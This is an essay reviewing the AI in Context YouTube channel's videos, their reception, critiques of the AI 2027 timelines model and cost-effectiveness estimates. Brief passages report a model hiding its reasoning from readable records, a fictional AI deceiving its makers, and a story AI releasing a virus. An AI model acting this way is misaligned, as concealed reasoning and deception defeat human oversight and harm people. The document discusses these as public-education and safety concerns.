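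The first of these problems looks less serious now than it did in March. Rob Wiblin concluded from OpenAI's published safety findings that Astra, then the company's strongest public model, could do major tasks without any visible reasoning and hide its thoughts at will (80,000 Hours). If he is right, a readable record protects much less than it seems to.

Floyd and his colleagues don't accept everything in the book. The title of the 80,000 Hours newsletter introducing the video, *If someone builds it, does everyone die?* (2026), turns the book's title into a question, and the team describes the book's argument as one of several for worrying about AI. But the argument clearly affected Floyd, who ends the video with Soares's analogy about a plane, which he says he can't get out of his head.

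80,000 Hours still encourages viewers to go into AI safety research, which is its clearest practical difference from Soares and Yudkowsky. After decades in the field, they decided that their research wouldn't achieve enough in time and turned to warning the public.

The team also interviewed Congressman Bill Foster, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, and Dean Ball, a former senior AI adviser to Trump, and says they had "very different reactions" to the book's claims. The resources page links to several critiques, including one by Will MacAskill, who co-founded 80,000 Hours.

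### OpenAI's board and Sam Altman

AI in Context's fourth video, *The fall and rise of Sam Altman*, came out around June 2026. It covers the OpenAI board's dismissal of its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023. Employees revolted, and five days later Altman was back and key board members were out. The video describes this as a public test in which the checks on power at OpenAI did not work well. The team wanted to examine what holds AI makers accountable, a question its earlier videos had never fully addressed.

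Altman's firing is relevant to *AI 2027*, where the future depends on a committee's vote on whether to stop using a dangerous AI. OpenAI's board used its formal authority to remove him but couldn't make the decision last. The parallel is loose, because the board was dismissing a person and no government officials took part. Still, it gives reason to doubt that a decision to slow down would last if most of the staff opposed it.

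The team asked several former board members and executives for interviews but got none, so the video relies largely on books and journalism. Floyd appears on camera, but the video's landing page, 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?*, credits the writing to Phoebe Brooks, who also directed and edited the video. The video is therefore weaker evidence of Floyd's own views than the MechaHitler video, for which he describes weeks of research.

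This appears to be the channel's latest long video. 80,000 Hours published many others about AI in the autumn of 2026, but Luisa Rodriguez and Rob Wiblin presented most of them separately from AI in Context.

### What viewers can do

The team's requests have become more specific over time.

| Video | For people who might change jobs | For everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| AI 2027, July 2025 | Links to courses, jobs and volunteering | Discuss it with friends and family, and share the video |
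| MechaHitler, October 2025 | Work in research, policy or communication, and apply for free career advice | Speak up online about safety failures and broken promises |
| *If Anyone Builds It*, March 2026 | Training resources and job leads | Introductory reading and a newsletter |
| OpenAI, June 2026 | Advice according to the viewer's employer, influence and skills | Share the video and join the newsletter |

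Near the end of the first video, Floyd says people don't have to choose between enthusiasm and dismissiveness, because they can also worry about AI a lot "and maybe do something about it" (Coconote transcript). The video left one early commenter on the launch post feeling dread and helplessness. The commenter thought YouTube's younger viewers would feel worse, since many students wouldn't graduate until after 2027, and asked for practical steps in later videos.

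Others objected to the steps the first video did offer. One person followed its links to 80,000 Hours' job board and found that three of the top five listings were at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which are trying to build AGI. They argued that safety work at such companies often helps sell products, and that inexperienced people may have little influence there. A staff member replied that the charity doesn't list jobs advancing AI capabilities at these companies, only roles it thinks can improve safety.

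The two sides disagree about how much good a safety-minded employee can do, and the video couldn't have settled that. But the critic also suggested labelling these jobs as high-risk or putting them in a separate category, which would have helped viewers whichever side is right. By autumn 2026, Wiblin was urging all staff at AI companies to reconsider whether their current role was the best way for them to have an impact.

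The MechaHitler video gives people who don't want a new career something to do. Floyd says AI companies are "remarkably responsive" to opinion online, and that Musk might act on a viewer's suggestion. But Floyd also describes a user complaining that Grok had named Trump and misinformation as threats to Western civilisation, after which Musk apologised and promised to fix it in the morning. Musk's responsiveness therefore has a drawback, because some people on X want the kind of meddling that Floyd is warning about.

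In December 2025, Messinger still wasn't sure what the team wanted viewers to do. The team released the book video three months later and admitted that it could have made the next steps clearer in the past. It built a landing page for people who wanted to learn more, gain skills or find a job. One commenter asked the team to add options outside AI safety work, such as donating or meeting others who shared the concern.

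The OpenAI landing page sorts visitors into employees of leading AI companies, people with political or public influence, and people with other useful professional skills or connections, and gives each group reasons to act now. It tells company employees that their influence may soon disappear, and that staff concerns about OpenAI's political activities led the company to make clarifications and commitments. This approach suits a careers charity, which gains most from reaching people with unusual influence. The page offers less to a worried viewer who is a student or retired.

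### What changes in Floyd's account of the danger

Floyd's basic explanation is still that companies are racing to build systems they can't reliably control, and that each has reasons to continue even when its leaders see the danger. In the MechaHitler video, Musk says that AI is coming whether he takes part or not, so he would rather be "a participant than a spectator". Floyd also keeps insisting that people can still change the outcome.

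Floyd relies less on dates after the first video. In July 2025 he told viewers that they had less time than they might think. By October he was saying that AI would improve but that it was hard to know how quickly. The argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* doesn't depend on a date.

The later videos also focus more on the people who run AI companies. *AI 2027* centers on an AI that deceives its makers, while the MechaHitler and OpenAI videos are mostly about executives, boards and rivalries. This makes the danger easier to believe in, because companies have already been managed badly. But bad management doesn't show that a superintelligent AI would have goals that lead to human extinction. Floyd still relies on the book's much more disputed argument for that claim.

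## How were the videos received, and is there evidence that they work?

The team expected its first video to get 15,000 to 50,000 views. 80,000 Hours was reporting more than three million by August 2025. In her retrospective on 24 December, Messinger reported 8.9 million views for that video and 2.7 million for the MechaHitler video, released in October, along with what the videos cost.

| | AI 2027 video | MechaHitler video |
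|---|---|---|
| Views | 8.9 million | 2.7 million |
| Watch hours (total time viewed) | 1.4 million | 419,000 |
| Average share of the video watched | 29% | 35% |
| New subscribers | About 197,000 | About 50,000 |
| Likes | 363,413 | 156,203 |
| Comments | 35,000 | 14,500 |
| Direct costs | About $50,000 | About $64,000 |
| Total cost, including staff time | About $160,000 | About $174,000 |

Messinger thought that views of both had "very much tailed off" by then, but the first video gained at least another million over the next three months. When the third video came out in March 2026, 80,000 Hours put the first at over 10 million views and the second at over 3 million. Around June, 80,000 Hours' *New video from AI in Context* gave a combined total of over 16 million for the first three, which suggests that the third, on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, had between one and three million.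 Every video with a published count has far exceeded the team's original expectations, though the later ones have had far fewer views than the first.

The share watched is less impressive. On average, viewers watched 29% of the first video, or about ten minutes out of 34. Some left within seconds and others stayed to the end, but a large part of the audience must have left before the two endings. These viewers also missed the caveats and experts' objections in the last quarter.

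The viewing figures for the MechaHitler video don't quite match. A commenter calculated from the percentages that the average viewer watched for about 13.5 minutes, but dividing watch hours by views gives just over nine minutes, about the same as for the first video. So the MechaHitler video may not have held people's attention for longer.

### Why so many people watched

Messinger guesses at many reasons for the first video's success, including the topic, the story format, the cinematic look, a strong opening, Floyd's charm and knowledge, and repeated changes to the title and thumbnail. 80,000 Hours also sent the video to 500,000 newsletter subscribers, but this probably mattered less than it seems, because the share of people who clicked on the video rose as YouTube began showing it to strangers.

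There is reasonable evidence that the topic contributed to the videos' success. A BBC World Service video about *AI 2027* was unusually successful for that channel, and one by the YouTuber Mithuna Yoganathan did about eight times as well as her average. *Should other EA cause areas try to copy the recent success*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, mentions a video from the channel Species that reached 8 million views in three weeks. The post raises the question of how much of this success came from talented presenters and how much from public interest in AI. The examples can't settle the question, since people tend to notice only the AI videos that do well.

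Comparing AI in Context's own videos is a little more informative, because the presenter and style stayed much the same while views fell by more than two-thirds from the first video to the second. Messinger suggests that the MechaHitler story was less novel, trailed off in its second half and was harder to share. Links from outside YouTube brought in 4% of the first video's traffic but only 1.1% of the second's.

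Hank Green, one of YouTube's best-known science presenters, told his followers to "watch this video and then watch it a second time" so that YouTube would recommend the MechaHitler video widely. According to Messinger, he hadn't posted there about anyone else's channel in the previous year. She couldn't see a clear effect on views, though many new subscribers said they had come because of him.

In 2026 "If you remember one AI disaster, make it this one" won the Webby People's Voice award for Best Documentary Storytelling. The public votes for that prize, so the win shows that the channel has enthusiastic fans. Messinger also reports good feedback in private from the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. She says someone who interviews important people found that the AI 2027 video was the one thing that "cut through". If that is right, a few such viewers could matter more than millions of others, but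 the remark is second-hand and she doesn't name the people involved.

### A story without an argument

Of the first video's like and dislike ratings, 97.3% were likes. The more substantial criticism came from people who already followed AI safety or effective altruism. Matt Reardon's main complaint, as Messinger summarises it, was that the video doesn't make an argument. He thought the MechaHitler video did better.

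Reardon has a point, because the video spends little time on why an AI would develop hostile goals. The team had deliberately chosen to tell a story, but later came to a view similar to Reardon's and gave a full argument in the third video.

The third video drew different complaints. One commenter on 80,000 Hours' launch post thought it might be too technical for a general audience and asked whether the team had tested it on viewers. Another didn't understand why Sable, the story's AI, released a virus or how this stopped its competitors. The video's argument is an improvement only if viewers can follow it, and view counts don't measure whether they did.

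### Missing caveats about the forecast

A commenter under the retrospective objected that the first video leaves out caveats that any discussion of *AI 2027* should put up front. The commenter said the forecast depends heavily on its authors' intuitions and on a disputed graph of AI progress. They also thought the video implied more agreement among experts than exists, and cited a 2025 survey in which 76% of respondents doubted that scaling up current approaches would lead to AGI.

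The commenter's most technical point was that the authors' modelling choices largely determine the dates, whatever data they put in. This comes from a critique of the scenario's timelines model by titotal, a blogger and computational physicist. *The practical value of flawed models*, a largely admiring reply, explains that much of the critique concerns the model's "superexponential" growth curve.

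The model uses METR's measurements of AI "time horizons". A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a person would need, that an AI can complete at a given success rate, in this case 80%. In the version titotal examined, the horizon starts at 15 minutes in 2025 and takes 4.5 months to double. On the superexponential curve, to which the forecasters gave a probability of roughly 40%, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The time needed for *n* doublings, in months, is therefore:

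4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) ÷ (1 − 0.9)

As *n* grows, 0.9ⁿ shrinks towards zero and the total approaches 45 months. The curve fits infinitely many doublings into less than four years, so the time horizon becomes infinite before the end of 2029. The starting horizon doesn't appear in the formula. When a Reddit user ran the simulation from 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, the most likely arrival date for a "superhuman coder" was still 2026, though the median was 2035.

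A curve like this can still be a useful approximation over a short period if good evidence supports it, but titotal found little. METR's graph had only 11 data points, and two different curves fitted them about equally well. One gave an infinite time horizon by 2030 and the other a horizon of a few months.

Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, accepted some of these criticisms and agreed to correct the write-up, but disagreed with titotal about method. He had also released a revised model, which titotal thought fixed only some of the problems. Others defended the forecast, arguing that people must plan for AI somehow and that an imperfect model may be better than none. One reader added that the policy problems would be much the same whether AI automated research in 2026 or 2033.

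This matters less for Floyd's video than for the report it retells. Floyd doesn't present the timelines model, and most of his story would still work if the dates were later. But he does tell viewers they may have little time. He could have added, with almost no harm to the video, one sentence saying that the dates were the authors' judgement and that critics disputed the modelling behind them.

### Putting people off

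Another Forum user, who thought *AI 2027* extrapolated too confidently from METR's graph, had shown the video to some acquaintances, who dismissed the channel as more AI hype and doom. This is only one anecdote, but it points to a limit of the view count, which includes people who watch for ten minutes and decide the whole subject is silly as well as people who are persuaded.

Some YouTube commenters reacted similarly. Messinger lists complaints that the first video was alarmist, too speculative, and wrong to frame events as a contest between the US and China. Others said language models are just "prediction tools" that could never become superintelligent.

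Viewers of the MechaHitler video also complained of alarmism. Some thought Floyd was too soft on Elon Musk and too willing to believe that nobody meant to make Grok offensive, while others found the video political or "woke". Messinger takes this balance as a sign that the team handled a difficult topic well. The opposing complaints do suggest that the video didn't simply appeal to one political side, but they don't show whether xAI's explanation deserved so much trust.

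### Which objections have aged badly

The claim that language models are too limited to matter looks much weaker than it did in 2025. Wiblin recalls that the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" in October of that year and "alien tools" two months later. Wiblin also points to the software engineering tasks that models can now complete. The survey the commenter cited is also a poor guide to what experts think now. The *AI 2027* team has moved its forecasts earlier again.

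None of this justifies the superexponential curve, because a forecast can turn out roughly right even if its model is badly built. Faster progress also doesn't provide the argument that Reardon found missing, or show that an advanced AI would turn against people. The complaint about China is, if anything, somewhat stronger now, since there is still no sign of the scenario's merged Chinese AI project.

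### What a minute of viewing is worth

The main public attempt to compare AI safety videos came in September 2025. Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen (2025), in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, proposed a unit called the quality-adjusted viewer minute, or QAVM:

QAVM = views × video length × share watched × Qa × Qf × Qm

The first three terms give the total minutes people spent watching. The others are weights that the assessor chooses:

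- **Qa** is the value of the audience. A random person anywhere in the world counts as 1, and someone with more influence or at a turning point in their career counts for more.
- **Qf** is how well the video gets its message across, and how important that message is. A minute of an average video by Robert Miles, an early AI safety YouTuber, counts as 1.
- **Qm** is how closely the message matches what the assessor wants people to hear, from −1 for the exact opposite to 1 for a perfect match.

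Dividing the result by cost gives QAVM per dollar. Abramovitch and Chen estimated that good AI safety channels produce 150 to 300 QAVM per dollar. For comparison, a dollar buys about 8 unweighted minutes of viewing through YouTube advertising, and would buy about 10 if people were paid the average global income to watch.

By Messinger's later figures, the AI 2027 video produced 84 million viewer minutes for $160,000, or 525 minutes per dollar before weighting. Abramovitch gave AI in Context a Qf weight of 0.5. If the other two weights are 1, the score is about 260. Raising Qa to 4, the value he gave the audience of another animated AI channel, increases the score to 1,050. The choice of weights can therefore change the score more than any cost savings by the producer.

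Much of the debate below the post was about whether minutes are the right measure. Jeff Kaufman would rather have 100 million people watch a two-minute introduction than 4 million watch for an hour, but the formula gives the hour-long option a higher score, 240 million minutes to 200 million. Abramovitch replied that short clips rarely lead anyone to act. Michael Dickens agreed with Kaufman that later minutes are worth less, and re-ranked ten channels using views as well as minutes. AI in Context came first or second in all three of his rankings, so its good result doesn't depend on counting minutes.

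It did depend on a single hit. Dickens wanted to adjust for this, and Messinger agreed in the comments that people should expect the next video to do worse. The next video did do worse, though 2.7 million views is still strong for a second attempt.

The underlying data were also questionable. Michaël Trazzi, who makes TikTok clips about AI, said that correcting his viewing and cost figures would raise his score from 18 to 389. Abramovitch stood by the cost estimate because it counted Trazzi's unpaid time. Miles said the post overstated his funding and omitted his most-watched videos, and so understated his cost-effectiveness by a factor of at least 12.

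### The team's own sums

Messinger used a simpler measure, cost per watch hour. Dividing $160,000 by 1.4 million watch hours gives about $0.11 an hour. She gives $0.39 for the MechaHitler video, but $174,000 divided by 419,000 hours is about $0.42.

Floyd had given Abramovitch a lower total for the first video, $126,000. Both estimates include about $50,000 in direct costs, but Floyd put staff time at about $75,000, while Messinger's total implies closer to $110,000. The difference hardly matters, since an hour of viewing costs $0.09 using Floyd's total.

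The value of an hour of viewing matters far more. Messinger compares it with an hour spent reading the 80,000 Hours website. Viewers are less likely than readers to be the kind of people the charity is looking for, and they are probably less attentive. But most of them would never have found 80,000 Hours otherwise. She considers any value from 1/3 to 1/300 of an hour of reading reasonable.

For the AI 2027 video, the equivalent of one reading hour then costs between about $0.33 and $33. Messinger says even the high figure is towards the lower end for programmes the charity considers worthwhile, though she doesn't give their costs. The same calculation for the MechaHitler video gives roughly $1.25 to $125. The argument that the channel is good value therefore relies heavily on its first video, unless a viewing hour is worth much more than her lowest estimate.

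### Did anyone change their mind, or their job?

A commenter called lilly compared measuring QAVMs to counting the bednets a charity hands out instead of the malaria cases it prevents. Viewing minutes are useful only if they lead to something else, such as a career change, a donation or a better-informed vote.

Some of these effects are measurable. Trazzi cited a video by Siliconversations, a small channel, that asked people to write to their political representatives. It led to about 2,000 emails from 80,000 views, a rate of 2.5%. A video by a much larger channel with the same campaign group produced fewer emails. Trazzi thought this was because Siliconversations had devoted its whole video to that one request. By that standard, AI in Context's first video was probably a weak way to get people to act, since its advice came in the final minutes and in a list of links below the video.

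Surveys can also test whether a video changes opinions. Otto, the founder of the Existential Risk Observatory, which informs the public about such risks, said the group had been running these surveys for years. *Paper Summary* describes an experiment with 500 people who watched or read media items about AI risk. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction rose from 13.5% to 20.3%, and videos had more effect than articles. The researchers didn't check how long the change lasted, and participants may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted. The experiment also didn't use Floyd's videos, so the result only makes it plausible that his videos shift opinion.

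80,000 Hours has not published a comparable test of AI in Context. Messinger wrote in December 2025 that the team lacked good data on who was watching or whether the videos changed anyone's behaviour. When asked in January 2026 what the team was evaluating for, she replied that "we don't yet have an end metric", called this her team's biggest open question, and hoped to have an answer within a quarter or two. Around June, the launch post for the fourth video said the channel was "shaping public conversation about transformative AI", but its evidence was 16 million views and the Webby.

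80,000 Hours does measure career changes in its other work. It surveyed 91 organisations about its job board and found around 181 new placements that it could attribute to the board. It could ask people who apply for career advice whether they first found the charity through one of Floyd's videos. That would miss viewers who take years to change jobs and those whose opinions changed but whose careers didn't.
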